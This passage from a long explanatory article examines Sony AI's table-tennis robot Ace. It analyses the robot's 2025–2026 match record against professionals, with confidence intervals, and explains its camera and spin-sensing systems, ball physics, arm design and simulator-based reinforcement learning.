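O'Brien and SlashGear both reported that two licensed umpires officiated each match in April 2025. According to the text of the June post, four umpires licensed by the Japanese association officiated the 2026 matches, but according to a note under the results, no external umpires were present at the internal sessions. Those sessions account for 14 of the 24 matches.

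There is no sign that the lack of an outside umpire helped Ace in its internal matches. It won 10 of 14 internal matches (71%) and 7 of 10 with external umpires (70%). Against men, it won two of five in each setting. The lack of an outside umpire could still matter in a close game, because umpires rule on questions such as whether a serve is legal and whether a ball has touched the edge of the table.

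Four of the 53 games ended 11–10, a score the usual two-point margin rules out. Under the T.League's match rules (2021), however, the first player to reach 11 points wins the game. The two-point margin applies only in the deciding game of a match, which starts at 6–6 to save time, and in the single extra game that settles a tied team contest.

Ace's matches did not quite follow the league's rules either, at least in the 2021 edition, which starts deciding games at 6–6 and requires a two-point lead to win them. Igarashi won a deciding game 11–10, and Ace won deciding games 11–0 against Shiomi and 11–5 against Kihara. None of these scores is possible under those rules. Sony AI seems to have applied the league's rule for ordinary games to every game. This may be why Nature Asia describes the April 2025 matches as following league rules while Sony AI refers to the rules of the international federation.

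The change had little effect on the totals. Ace won two of the four 11–10 games and lost the other two, and each time the winner of the game also won the match. But each of Igarashi's two matches included one of these games, so his 1–1 result could easily have been 2–0 to either side.

The 2026 matches were also short, at best of three games, a length that USA Table Tennis' *Basic Rules of Table Tennis* associates with social play. Singles in the T.League are normally best of five, and Olympic singles are best of seven, according to NBC Olympics. A shorter match gives the weaker side a slightly better chance. A player who wins 40% of games would win 35% of best-of-three matches, 32% of best-of-five matches and 29% of best-of-seven matches. A shorter match also gives a person less time to work out how the robot plays, although most of these opponents played two or more matches in a row.

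### How strong the opponents were

Sony AI's results table lists each opponent's best world ranking, which makes the field look stronger than it was in 2026. Hirano reached fifth in July 2017 but was 31st when she played Ace. Nagao, Shiomi and Ryuzaki reached their best positions in 2017 or 2018 and no longer had a singles ranking. The post says that Ace beat "seven ranked professionals", but only four of them had a ranking in April 2026. Elsewhere it says more accurately that the rankings were current or recent.

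World rankings are based on results in international events, so a player can lose a ranking by no longer entering them, without playing badly. Ryuzaki was half of the T.League's best men's doubles pair in 2023–24 and was still playing in the league in 2026.

The two strongest women were active internationals or had been until very recently. Kihara was ranked 26th in the world, the highest of any player Ace has beaten, and won a world tour mixed doubles title about two months later, according to Excite News' *【卓球】日本勢3種目で頂点*. Hirano, who was 26, had placed fifth in the singles at the 2024 Olympics. Her league club announced in June 2026 that she was leaving, according to Kyodo News' *卓球・平野美宇が神奈川退団 五輪出場「新たな目標に挑戦」*.

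The T.League's 2021 rules sort players into four classes, each with several ways to qualify. A player can enter the top class with a recent world ranking in the top 20 or a place in the last eight of the Olympic singles within about four years. A recent ranking in the top 40 qualifies a player for the second class, and one in the top 60 for the third. The lowest class is for other players the league considers able to compete with those in the third. By these criteria, Hirano would be in the top class and Kihara at least in the second. On their rankings alone, all four men would be in the lowest.

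Ace therefore did best against the strongest women and worst against men from far down the men's rankings. The men's and women's rankings are separate, so this does not mean that Ace plays better against stronger opponents. A man ranked around 200th may well be harder for Ace to beat than a woman ranked around 30th, and Hirano thinks Ace struggles with male players' serves and power.

### How much 24 matches can show

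Ace's win rate over a few matches is an estimate of how often it would win in the long run. The table therefore gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the exact method for small samples. Each interval is a range of long-run win rates reasonably compatible with the result. If Ace's long-run rate were at the bottom of the range, it would do this well or better only 2.5% of the time, and if the rate were at the top, it would do this badly or worse equally rarely.

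| Matches | Won by Ace | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite players, April 2025 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 15–95% |
| All professionals, 2026 | 17 of 24 | 71% | 49–87% |
| Women, 2026 | 13 of 14 | 93% | 66–100% |
| Men, 2026 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% |
| External umpires, 2026 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 35–93% |

The April 2025 interval is wide enough to be consistent with a robot much worse or much better than the elite players. The 2026 matches against women are enough to show that Ace was the stronger side against those four opponents. The 2026 matches against men do not show whether it would win more than half of such matches.

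Even these ranges are too narrow, because the calculation treats the matches as independent. Ace played 14 matches against women, but it faced only four players, and six of the matches were against Shiomi. If her style suits the robot, all six results will tend to go the same way. They are much better evidence of how Ace performs against Shiomi than of how it performs against professional women in general.

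Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of matches by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of matches per opponent and *ρ* measures how similar the results against the same opponent are. *ρ* is 0 if those results are no more alike than results against different opponents, and 1 if they are identical. Nobody has measured *ρ* for Ace. If it were 0.5, the 14 matches against women would count as about six independent matches, as would the 10 against men.

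A stricter approach counts each opponent once. Ace won most of its matches against each of the four women, which gives an interval of about 40–100%, and against one of the four men, which gives about 1–81%. This also weakens the evidence for a gap between Ace's results against men and women. If Ace were equally good against both, a gap as large as the one in 2026 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time with independent matches. With one result per opponent, a split this favourable against women would arise about one time in 14.

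The earlier rounds offer some evidence that Ace does better against professional women than against professional men. Across all three rounds, it faced six professional men and clearly beat only Okano. It also faced six professional women and lost only to Ando, who played the much weaker robot of April 2025.

The record has other problems that confidence intervals don't capture. The professionals were volunteers, not a random sample of the league. Ace kept changing, so the record combines results from different versions. Guilherme Maeda, who leads Ace's performance evaluation, told Sony AI that warm-up, fatigue and confidence can affect how a person plays on the day. Opponents played between two and four matches in a session, and the June post does not explain who decided when to stop, or on what basis.

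The record may also be incomplete. The June post says it includes all matches against the eight listed opponents, but it mentions that Ace's training used shots from "other internal assessments against professional players". These assessments could be the sessions marked with an asterisk or other matches whose results Sony AI has not published.

### Is Ace better than expert players?

By spring 2026 Ace was almost certainly better than the elite players it had met a year earlier. The direct evidence is limited to the published results, five wins in seven matches, but Ace later regularly beat professional women, who play at a much higher level than strong amateurs.

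Sony AI's phrase "consistently outperforming professional players" is fair for Ace's matches against women but wrong for its matches against men. Ace beat all four women it played, including two in the world's top 35, and lost one match out of 14. The men won six of their ten matches against it, and one ranked 357th beat it three times without losing a game. A more accurate claim would be that Ace beats most professional women and is competitive with professional men outside the top 100.

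Hirano estimated that Ace would rank in the top ten among women but only about 50th among men. She said the robot makes no mistakes in a steady rally, but a man with a better serve or more power could break through its defence.

The results are consistent with her view of the women's game, although Ace has not played a woman who was in the top ten at the time. Her estimate for men seems to overrate Ace. A man ranked 50th should usually beat men ranked around 200th or lower, but Ace lost four of its seven matches against the three such opponents it played, Okano, Igarashi and Ono. She also based that estimate on her own four games, all of which she lost, and on her knowledge of the men's game, not on matches between Ace and leading men.

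Sony AI's measurements suggest that spin is one reason stronger players may still beat Ace. In the 2026 matches, Ace hit the ball about as fast as the professionals but could not produce their most extreme spin. The professionals hit about as fast as the April 2025 players but with much more spin. The June post suggests that Ace could climb further up the professional ranks if it learned to generate more spin.

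The two matches against Hirano on 21 April are the latest in the record, and Ace does not seem to have played in public since. In October 2026, Sony AI's project website still listed only opponents from 2025. None of the eight professionals in the record was in the world's top 20 when they played Ace, so it is still unknown how Ace would do against the best men or women.

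## How Ace sees the ball and moves the racket

When an opponent hits the ball, Ace has a fraction of a second to measure the shot and move the racket to meet it. Cameras around the court track the ball's position and spin, the policy turns those measurements into movement commands, and the arm carries out the stroke. These steps continue while the ball is in the air, so Ace can correct a stroke it has already begun.

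### Locating the ball

Nine of Ace's twelve cameras are conventional ones that each take 200 whole frames a second. A ball moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 centimetres between frames. Torrente, Maeda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* that software picks the ball out of each frame by its colour and shape.

One camera shows the ball's direction but not its distance, so the ball could be anywhere along a straight line from the lens. A second camera in a different place gives a second line, and the ball must be where the two lines cross. This method is called triangulation. In practice the lines never quite meet because every picture contains small errors, so the usual estimate is the point closest to all of them. Extra cameras help average out the errors and keep the system working when a player's body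 hides the ball from some of the cameras.

*Event-based Gaze Control System for Accurate Real-time Spin Estimation* (Hu, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nine cameras locate the ball to within about 3 millimetres in a space 14 metres long, 7 metres wide and 5 metres high. That is accurate enough for position, but speed takes longer to measure. If two positions taken 5 milliseconds apart were each wrong by 3 millimetres in opposite directions, the calculated speed would be wrong by 1.2 metres per second. A good estimate of speed therefore has to combine several readings, and the ball keeps moving while the cameras take them.

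### Reading the spin

Spin is harder to measure, because the only useful mark on the plain white ball is its printed logo, which ordinary cameras struggle to follow. A ball spinning 150 times a second turns 54 degrees during a one-millisecond exposure, which smears the logo. At 200 frames a second, the same ball makes three-quarters of a turn between frames, which looks the same as a quarter-turn the other way.

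Ace's other three cameras use event-based sensors, in which each pixel signals a change in brightness as it happens rather than at the next frame. The edge of a moving logo therefore leaves a trail of precisely timed signals, or events. In *Table tennis ball spin estimation with an event camera*, Gossard, Krismer and colleagues (2024) presented what they believed was the first use of such a camera to measure spin in table tennis. Their average error for a ball in flight was about 11 revolutions per second in spin rate and 33 degrees in the direction of the spin axis. An error of 33 degrees could make a mostly topspin shot appear to have a good deal of sidespin.

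Sony AI's main improvement was to aim the camera at the ball. A fixed camera that covers the whole court records the ball as a few pixels, and most of its events come from the ball's flight rather than its rotation. Each of Ace's event cameras has a telephoto lens with a field of view of about 1.8 degrees. At 3 metres, the view is about 9 centimetres wide, a little more than twice the width of the ball.

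Two small mirrors in front of the event camera's lens turn to keep the ball in view, using positions from the nine frame cameras and corrections from the event camera's image. The mirrors are light enough to follow an object crossing at about 855 metres per second at that distance. A liquid lens refocuses in about 3 milliseconds as the ball comes closer. Because the mirrors follow the ball's flight, most of the remaining events come from its spin.

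Hu and colleagues tested the benefit by placing one of these systems beside a fixed event camera and launching 30 balls marked with dots. With the fixed camera, the methods that gave any result measured the direction of flight instead of the spin, with average errors of at least 60 degrees in the spin axis. With the aimed camera, the best method had average errors of 2.1% in the spin rate and 5.4 degrees in the axis.

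That method works by testing possible spins. For each candidate, the software rotates every event back by the angle the ball would have turned since a chosen moment. If the candidate is right, events from the same edge of the logo land on the same spot, and the logo appears sharp. If it is wrong, they smear across the ball. The software scores sharpness by how unevenly the events are spread over the ball's surface, and chooses the spin that maximises

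Var(*I*(*ω*)),

where *ω* is the candidate spin, *I*(*ω*) is the map of events after the rotation, and Var is the variance of the counts in that map.

Each estimate takes about 37 milliseconds on average, which is too slow for a match. Hu and colleagues therefore used the method to label recordings of real shots, and trained a neural network on them to estimate spin directly. The network uses the last 15 milliseconds of events to estimate the spin and the uncertainty of that estimate. It tends to underestimate heavy spin, so a graphics processor then tries other rates of spin around the same axis. The full process has a latency of 3 milliseconds and gives 750 readings a second, although Sony AI's blog post puts the figure at up to 700.

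The faster method is less accurate. In the half of its estimates with the lowest uncertainty, the spin rate differed from the slow method's by an average of 8.8% and the axis by 6.4 degrees. Errors also grew with the spin rate, so Ace's estimates are least reliable on some of the shots that are hardest to return. This is partly because the training data contained few balls with very heavy spin.

The logo can also face away from a camera, so Ace views the ball from three places and uses the reading with the lowest uncertainty. It also averages up to 45 recent readings, assuming that spin stays constant until the ball hits something. In seven matches against elite players, the logo was hidden for more than half of the flight in only 2.2% of 2,642 flights.

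### What spin does to the ball

A spinning ball drags air around with it and deflects the airflow to one side, which pushes the ball towards the other. This push is the Magnus force. Conti, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis*, use a formula equivalent to

*F* = *C* *ρ* *V* (*ω* × *v*).

Here *ρ* is the air density, *V* is the ball's volume, *v* is its velocity and *ω* is its spin, a vector along the axis of rotation. *C* is a coefficient that has to be measured. Because of the cross product *ω* × *v*, the force acts at right angles to both the axis and the direction of travel, so topspin makes the ball dip, backspin makes it float, and sidespin bends its path left or right.

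Conti and colleagues fitted *C* to flights recorded in 277 games. For a 2.7-gram ball travelling at 10.5 metres per second with topspin of 280 radians per second (rad/s), their coefficients give a downward force of about 85% of the ball's weight. At constant speed, the ball would drop almost 30 centimetres further than a ball without spin over the length of the table.

More spin can make the ball curve less, because *C* changes with both speed and spin. At the same speed, the force falls to about 60% of the ball's weight at 440 rad/s, then rises above the ball's weight at 700 rad/s. A model with a constant *C* that was correct at 280 rad/s would predict more than twice the true force at 440 rad/s. A robot using that model would misjudge the ball's path, and an opponent could exploit the mistake.

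Spin also changes the bounce, because the bottom of the ball rubs against the table. Before some small corrections, Conti and colleagues' model gives the forward speed after the bounce as

*v*′ = *v* − *α*(*v* − *rω*),

where *v* is the forward speed before the bounce, *r* is the ball's radius of 2 centimetres, and *ω* is positive for topspin and negative for backspin. The term in brackets is the speed at which the bottom of the ball slides over the table. The factor *α* depends on friction and on how hard the ball lands, and it is never more than 0.4.

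If a ball without spin lands with a downward speed of 3 metres per second and a forward speed of 6, friction reduces its forward speed to about 4.6 metres per second. With topspin of 400 rad/s, the bottom of the ball moves backwards against the table, so friction increases the forward speed to 6.8. Backspin has the opposite effect. A ball with the same downward speed but a forward speed of only 1 metre per second and backspin of 400 rad/s bounces back towards the net.

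A ball that spins around its direction of travel, like a corkscrew, does not curve in flight because the cross product of its spin and velocity is zero, but it jumps sideways when it bounces. A robot that inferred spin only from the ball's path could not detect this spin before the bounce, which is a good reason for Ace to watch the logo.

The last effect comes when the ball meets the racket. Backspin sends the ball downwards off the rubber, so the player has to angle the racket upwards to clear the net. This contact is the hardest part to model. For a typical flight, Conti and colleagues' model was wrong by about 8 millimetres. When it predicted from just before the ball hit Ace's racket until the ball came down, its median error was 15 centimetres, and a quarter of the errors were larger than about 25 centimetres. A standard earlier model had a median error of 37 centimetres. With the newer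 model's accuracy, Ace can aim at a region of the table, but not reliably at its edge.

### Why people have to anticipate

A ball hit at 20 metres per second would cross the table in 0.14 seconds without drag. With the drag Conti and colleagues measured, it would slow to about 14 metres per second by the far end and take about 0.16 seconds.

Ace's total latency is 20.2 milliseconds. A ball moving at 20 metres per second travels 0.4 metres in that time. Sony AI puts the latency of elite players at 230 milliseconds, in which the same ball would travel 4.6 metres, or about 3.6 metres allowing for drag. Either distance would take it past a player standing at the end of the table.

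Perception accounts for about half of Ace's latency, or 10.2 milliseconds according to Sony AI's project website. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured lag of less than 6 milliseconds between the commands and the arm's movement. If the two figures can be added, about 4 milliseconds remain for computing the command and everything else.

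Ace's shorter reaction time matters most in fast exchanges. Mukai and colleagues write that the ball often spends less than 0.25 seconds in flight between shots. If it spent exactly 0.25 seconds, Ace would have about 230 milliseconds left to move after its latency, while a person would have 20. But they also cite a 1991 study of top players in which an average of 0.66 seconds passed between the opponent's shot and the player's own. At that pace, a person who takes 230 milliseconds to react has more than 0.4 seconds left to move.

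Players cope with the faster shots by starting to respond before they have all the information. According to *Blink Behaviour, Pupil Diameter, and Technical Performance* (2026), a study of elite men, players take cues from the opponent, the contact between racket and ball, and the first part of the ball's flight. They use these cues to prepare for a likely shot, though their guess may be wrong, and adjust as the ball arrives.

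Human eyes cannot follow the whole flight either. *Table tennis players use superior saccadic eye movements* explains that smooth tracking becomes difficult once a target moves faster than 60 to 70 degrees per second. A ball passing half a metre from a player's eyes at only 10 metres per second moves at more than 1,100 degrees per second. Players therefore tend to follow the ball just after the opponent hits it, and then their gaze jumps ahead to where they expect the ball to go, as *Spatial Accuracy of Predictive Saccades Determines the Performance of Continuous Visuomotor Action* describes. Experts rely on this more than weaker players do. In *Visual Strategies for Eye and Head Movements During Table Tennis Rallies*, experts kept their eyes on the ball for less time than semi-experts and looked away earlier as the tempo rose.

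Ace can keep measuring the ball long after a person has had to commit to a stroke, which some critics consider unfair. This advantage is most useful when the ball moves unpredictably, such as after clipping the net. Sony AI's press release lists quick reactions to such balls among the results from April 2025.

Even with low latency, the robot must predict the ball's path, because its arm takes time to reach the ball. In *Bridging the sim2real gap in the table tennis robot*, Bi, Conti and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast the ball's position, velocity and spin up to 300 milliseconds ahead from its last 12 recorded positions and spins. They replayed 200 recorded rally shots by professionals to a simulated robot. The robot returned 117 of them using forecasts of about 120 milliseconds ahead, while a version using forecasts of about 175 milliseconds returned 92. The paper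 does not state that Ace used this network in its matches, but the result shows why a robot benefits from being able to wait and use a shorter forecast.

### The arm

Ace's arm has eight joints, two that slide and six that rotate. Dürr said in a report carried by Onmanorama that a robot needs at least eight to play competitively. Placing the racket takes three, orienting it takes two, and controlling how fast and hard it strikes takes another three. Orientation needs only two because spinning a flat racket in its own plane does not change the direction it faces.

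Ace's two sliding joints move the whole arm sideways and towards or away from the table. The third, fourth and fifth rotating joints have parallel axes, so their speeds add up in a single swing, much as the shoulder, elbow and wrist do in a throw. The first two rotating joints tilt and turn the plane of that swing, and the sixth adjusts the angle of the racket.

The arm is symmetrical and has no separate forehand and backhand. Between points it holds the racket pointing away from the table, from where it can swing to either side.

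Sony AI based the arm's specifications on human players. Mukai and colleagues recorded two advanced players with experience in a university league, and decided that the racket had to cover an area 3.6 metres square, including the robot's half of the table. It also had to reach 20 metres per second, the racket speed of an elite player's smash, and complete a swing and return every 0.8 seconds. In a test, the finished arm reached 22 metres per second while keeping to that cycle.

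At these speeds, air resistance is a serious load. In a simulation, air moving at 20 metres per second pushed on the racket with a force of 5.8 newtons, more than three times the racket's weight. A commercial industrial arm the team tried earlier sometimes shut down because its motors could not supply enough torque (turning force).

Larger motors solve only part of the problem, because they add weight that the other motors have to move. Sony AI also made the structure lighter using topology optimisation, in which software removes material wherever it contributes little to a part's stiffness. The team 3D-printed the resulting irregular, branching shapes in a light alloy. Mukai and colleagues report that redesigning two arm links and two parts of the base reduced their combined mass from 15.5 to 10.6 kilograms.

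A computer sends new target positions to the motors every millisecond, so the targets can change five times between camera frames. The arm follows with a short delay, which left the racket 12.8 centimetres behind its target when it was moving fastest, far enough to miss the ball. The delay is predictable, and the team built it into the simulator so that the policy could learn to allow for it.

The model of the arm's movement predicted the racket's position to within 0.6 millimetres on average, well inside the target of 4 millimetres. But this figure comes from motor sensors, which cannot detect the arm bending. Conti and colleagues estimate that bending, calibration errors and manufacturing tolerances can leave the racket about 8 millimetres and 0.7 degrees off from the sensor readings. Mukai and colleagues had aimed for an error below 0.003 radians, or about 0.17 degrees, because they calculated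 that an error that large would move a long shot's landing point by 10 centimetres. By the same geometry, 0.7 degrees could move it by 40 centimetres or more. The arm is fast enough for professional play, but its accuracy on the hardest shots is less certain than the motor readings suggest.

### Measured speed and spin

In the April 2025 matches, Ace returned more than 75% of shots at spins of up to 450 rad/s, according to the press release. The release gives no rate for heavier spin, and professional shots can approach 1,000 rad/s, so elite players could hit shots with more spin than Ace was known to handle reliably. Ace still did far better than DeepMind's robot, whose return rate fell to zero as backspin increased.

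According to Sony AI's project website, Ace returned balls at up to 19.6 metres per second. Conti and colleagues cite a maximum of 35 metres per second for the sport, so Ace was fast enough for most rallies but well short of the hardest human smashes. Dürr said in the April 2026 blog post that as opponents hit harder, the team found that its simulator overestimated drag and predicted that very fast balls would come down earlier than they did.

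Sony AI then upgraded the robot for its matches against professionals. In its June 2026 post, Sony AI says it cut ball-detection latency from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds. A ball moving at 20 metres per second therefore travels 3 centimetres less before Ace detects it, a small gain compared with Ace's 4-metre advantage over a person.

The changes to the arm were larger. Sony AI cut a further 4 kilograms or more from two parts of the base, according to the post. These appear to be the pedestal and the supporting arm in Mukai and colleagues' paper, which together became 4.1 kilograms lighter. Sony AI also fitted stronger motors to the first two rotating joints. In the older design, the second joint's motor had less than 6% of its available torque to spare at the most demanding moment of a set of recorded strokes. In a simulation of the new design, it had 54% to spare, although the simulation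 also included lighter plastic gears that the team decided not to use.

With the new hardware and a retrained policy, Ace hit the ball faster and with more spin. In April 2026 Stone said that the robot had not been hitting as hard or with as much spin as people, "but now it is". The measurements from the 2026 matches only partly support his claim, because Ace matched the professionals' speed but not their heaviest spin.

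Torrente and colleagues compared Ace's serves with 1,243 by professionals and found that Ace's had more spin from February 2026. Its serves have reached a spin of 550 rad/s and a speed of 6.7 metres per second. Serving is easier for the robot in one respect, because it tosses the ball itself and can replay a movement planned in advance. In a rally, it has to create the spin while responding to the opponent's shot.

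Heavy spin alone won few points. In February 2026, when Ace's serves first had more spin than the professionals' serves, only two of its 125 serves won the point directly. For the March matches, the team prioritized topspin and sidespin and replaced serves that had tended to lead to lost points. The serves also became faster on average. Ace then won 23 points directly from 109 serves, although all three opponents were professionals, whereas two of the three in February had been elite players.

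## How Ace learned its strokes and chooses among them

During a rally, Ace's policy moves the arm in response to the ball. Ace chooses what kind of shot to try next in a separate, much simpler step. A serve doesn't depend on what the opponent has just done, so Sony AI searches for good serving movements in advance.

### Practice in simulation

According to Sony AI's project website, Ace's training data is synthetic but initialised from moments in recorded human play. In effect, the simulator sends a ball towards a simulated Ace with a position, speed and spin much like those of a ball that a person once hit.

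The policy has to return the ball using only realistic sensor readings like those it would get on a real court, not the simulator's exact values. It turns these readings into commands for the joints. The simulator calculates whether the racket hits the ball and where the ball lands, and the reward depends on the result. Walia says the policy practiced for millions of virtual rallies.

People supply the incoming balls, but Ace learns its strokes in a simulator and keeps those that work there, whether or not any person plays that way. Dürr told Dunham that Ace does not learn from watching people play, and that it therefore reacts differently from human players and creates surprising situations. AlphaGo's first policy network, by contrast, began by learning to predict human moves.

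In its press release, Sony AI describes the method as "model-free", with no reliance on pre-programmed models. In reinforcement learning, model-free means that the policy goes straight from sensor readings to a command, without first working out the consequences of several possible commands. This saves time in a rally. Training still depended heavily on models, because the simulator calculated every flight, bounce and racket contact from physics that the team had fitted to real shots.

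### Why a better-informed critic helps

A policy could learn from rewards alone, but slowly, because each stroke involves many commands and a missed ball does not show which of them caused the miss. Ace's training therefore uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a particular action in a particular situation. The policy adjusts towards actions with high estimates. The critic is not needed after training.

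Ace's critic receives perfect information from the simulator, including data no camera could supply in a match. Sony AI calls it a privileged critic. Other researchers call the arrangement asymmetric, because the critic receives more information than the policy it helps train.

Suppose Ace's readings fit two balls equally well, one with topspin of 300 rad/s and the other with 500, and a certain stroke lands the first on the table but sends the second too far. A critic that received only the readings could at best estimate a 50% chance of success, because the same readings and stroke would sometimes lead to success and sometimes to failure. A critic that also receives the true spin can learn that the stroke works on the first ball and fails on the second. The policy still can't tell the balls apart, so the stroke's average rating over many repetitions remains 50%, but each individual rating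 is more accurate.

Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, define the quantity that an informed critic tries to estimate as

*Q*(*s*, *z*, *a*) = E[*R*₀ + *γR*₁ + *γ*²*R*₂ + … | *s*, *z*, *a*].

Here *s* is the true state of the world, *z* is the policy's summary of its readings so far, and *a* is the action. *R*₀, *R*₁ and so on are the rewards that follow, *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over everything that might happen. An ordinary critic estimates *Q*(*z*, *a*), which leaves out *s* and equals the informed version averaged over all the true states consistent with *z*.

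*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) proves more generally that giving the critic any extra information about the true state does not change the average direction of the policy's learning, as long as the critic also has the policy's full history of readings. Lambrechts and colleagues note that earlier methods, which gave the critic the true state without this history, could push the policy in the wrong direction.

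The advantage comes from the way critics learn. A critic normally corrects an estimate before the rally ends, by comparing it with the next few rewards plus its own estimate a few steps later. If different true states can produce the same readings, which researchers call aliasing, the later estimate may be wrong in a way that more practice does not fix, and the error spreads to the earlier estimate.

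Lambrechts and colleagues calculated a limit on how large the errors can be after a given amount of training. The limit for an ordinary critic includes terms caused by aliasing, which disappear for an informed critic. In theory the best possible policy is the same with either critic, so the expected gain is faster learning. The proof gives good reason to expect Sony AI's method to work but doesn't guarantee it, because the proof covers critics with a simple linear form, not networks with millions of weights.

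Dürr did not expect it to work on a physical robot. In Sony AI's April blog post, he says the results "totally blew my mind" because the policy had learned to combine its sensor readings and anticipate the ball's path without instructions for doing either.

The post says that Dürr had seen a version of the method in GT Sophy. A later racing program from Sony AI and its collaborators is a closer match. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) trained it in Gran Turismo 7 and describe it in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*. The original GT Sophy raced on exact data from the game, but the newer program's policy receives only a small picture of the road ahead and readings from the car itself. During training, its critic also gets the exact shape of the track and the positions and speeds of up to 14 nearby cars. In tests on a Tokyo circuit, the program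 started last of 20 cars and won by larger margins than a human world champion.

### Whether Ace practised against itself

Accounts of Ace's training differ on whether it included self-play. In Sony AI's April post, Spranger says, "The robot plays against itself to improve." Walia also says the virtual rallies included self-play. The project website mentions only data that start from human play. Dürr told Dunham that Ace "is trained by itself in simulation," which fits either account.

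Sony AI's June post makes self-play look less important. According to the post, the team added balls from real matches to a collection of practice shots, and Ace has to face progressively stronger people to gain experience of how they play. A robot that learned mainly by playing itself would need human opponents less, because its simulated opponent would improve along with it.

Both accounts could be true if a recorded human shot started a virtual rally and a copy of Ace then returned the ball. Or Spranger may have meant only that the robot practises on its own. But the June post is more detailed than his remark, and it suggests that human shots mattered more than self-play.

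The difference can affect how well a robot plays. In *From Hitter to Player*, researchers trained a simulated humanoid robot to return launched balls, then gave two copies of its network the same amount of extra training. One copy practised on more launched balls, while the other played rallies against an earlier version of itself. In test rallies, the second copy made more legal returns and placed the ball more accurately than the first.

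AlphaGo Zero needed no human games because it learned by playing against itself. Ace's practice, if it does start mostly from recorded shots, is limited by what its past opponents could do. One advantage would be that Ace practises on balls people really hit, whereas Go programs that learned only from self-play turned out to be vulnerable to kinds of play they had never encountered.

### From the simulator to the robot

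According to the paper, which Sony AI quotes in its April post, the policy transfers "without additional fine-tuning on the real system", meaning that the network's weights did not change in response to real play.

Real play still influenced Ace through the simulator. According to the April post, better cameras gave the team cleaner data, which improved the physics models. Training on the improved simulator made the robot more competitive, so its opponents hit faster shots with more spin, which gave the team new data. For the 2026 matches, the team revised its models of the ball's flight, its bounce on the table and its contact with the racket. The simulator combines physical equations with machine-learning models that predict the equations' errors.

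The phrase "without additional fine-tuning" is therefore accurate for any one version of Ace, but between versions the team used real matches to correct the simulator and then retrained the policy.

The simulator overestimated drag on very fast balls, so the policy could learn a smash that landed in simulation but missed the real table. "In reality, it flies too far," Dürr says in the post.

Even a small error matters at this speed. A ball hit horizontally without spin at 20 metres per second, from 25 centimetres above table height, lands about 3.8 metres away if drag slows it to 14 metres per second over the length of the table. If the true drag were a fifth lower, the ball would land about 13 centimetres further on, far enough for a deep shot to miss the table.

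The critic could not have detected this mistake. It had perfect information only about the simulated ball, so it would have rated the smash highly.

### How Ace picks a shot

To keep Ace's returns from becoming predictable, Sony AI trained a bank of separate networks in April 2025 and had the robot draw from them during play. Nature Asia reports that Ace won points with diverse types of spin, not just faster shots.

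For the 2026 matches, Sony AI replaced the bank with a single network with nine skills. Each skill combines one of three aims (left, middle or right) with one of three spins (backspin, topspin or "free", which presumably leaves the spin to the network). The network takes the chosen skill as an extra input, which the team fed into several layers during training. In a match, Ace samples a skill for each shot, and the network computes the movement.

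| | April 2025 | February–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control in rallies | Bank of separate networks | One network with nine skills |
| Weights in the policy | About 2.2 million | About 4.5 million |
| Weights in the critic | About 6.4 million | About 51.5 million |
| Search for serves | Genetic algorithm | Bayesian optimisation |
| Tosses used in the search | One | A range |

(The 2025 network sizes are estimates, calculated from Sony AI's statement that the policy roughly doubled and the critic grew about eightfold.)

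The critic could grow much more than the policy because it is used only during training. A larger critic takes more computing time but does not slow the robot, while the policy must produce commands as the ball approaches. According to Sony AI's website, the control cycle runs 1,000 times a second, but Walia writes that Ace recalculates its path every few tens of milliseconds. Both figures could be right if the network sets a path at the slower rate and the motors receive points along it every millisecond.

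According to the June post, the larger networks substantially increased the reward the policy earned in training. Their effect on the results against professionals is harder to isolate, because the team also changed the arm, the physics models, the practice shots and the reward itself.

As the practice shots came closer to professional level, Ace had less time to react. Sony AI responded with a new reward for getting into position early, which is in outline proportional to

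*D* × Δ*t* / Δ*x*.

*D* depends on the arm's dexterity when it hits the ball, which probably means how freely the arm can move from that posture. Δ*t* is the time between the bounce and the hit, and Δ*x* is how far the robot's base moves in that time. The reward is greatest if Ace reaches the right place before the ball bounces, stays there and hits from a posture that gives the arm high dexterity. With *D* and Δ*t* unchanged, cutting the movement after the bounce from 40 centimetres to 10 would quadruple the reward.

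Hirano's impression of Ace closely fits this reward. She told Sony AI that Ace "moves ahead quickly, stops, and then hits", which she found made its shots hard to predict. In her experience, few strong human players hit while moving either. By 2026 Sony AI was explicitly rewarding Ace's policy for anticipating the ball, which it may have learned to do without instructions in 2025.

Ace chooses a skill in a much less sophisticated way than it plays a stroke. Sony AI says on its website that Ace's design separates "strategic decision-making" from motor control, but the website and the June post describe the decision as sampling, intended to add variety and make Ace less predictable. The sampling seems to achieve this, as Taira told Sony AI that Ace was "very hard to predict", in comments that Dunham reported.

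However, sampling shots for variety does not exploit an opponent's mistakes. If a player is stranded on one side of the table and the three aims are equally likely, Ace hits to the opposite side only one time in three. DeepMind's weaker robot was more advanced in this respect because it adjusted its choices to the opponent.

*From Hitter to Player* gives some idea of what Ace might gain from choosing its shots better. After teaching its humanoid robot to hit, the team froze the network that controls the strokes and trained a second one to choose which of nine regions the ball should land in. The second network received the ball's last five positions, both players' positions and its own previous target. It earned one point for winning a rally and lost one for losing it, with small bonuses for legal returns and, early in training, for hitting the chosen region, but none of these rewards specified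 where to aim.

The researchers then had the trained network play simulated rallies against robots that had the same strokes but chose their targets in simpler ways. It won 89% of points against a robot that always aimed for the centre, 82% against one that chose at random, and 73% against one that always aimed as far from its opponent as possible. A player who wins 82% of points would win practically every game to 11. The network tended to aim away from the opponent and away from its own last target.

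Ace would probably gain less than this. A random choice of stroke is harder for people to guess, but being unpredictable gave no advantage in the simulation, where the robots responded to the ball without trying to guess the next shot. The simulation also ignored spin. Still, the result shows that two robots with the same strokes can differ greatly in strength, and that Ace could improve without a faster arm or better cameras.

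### Serves

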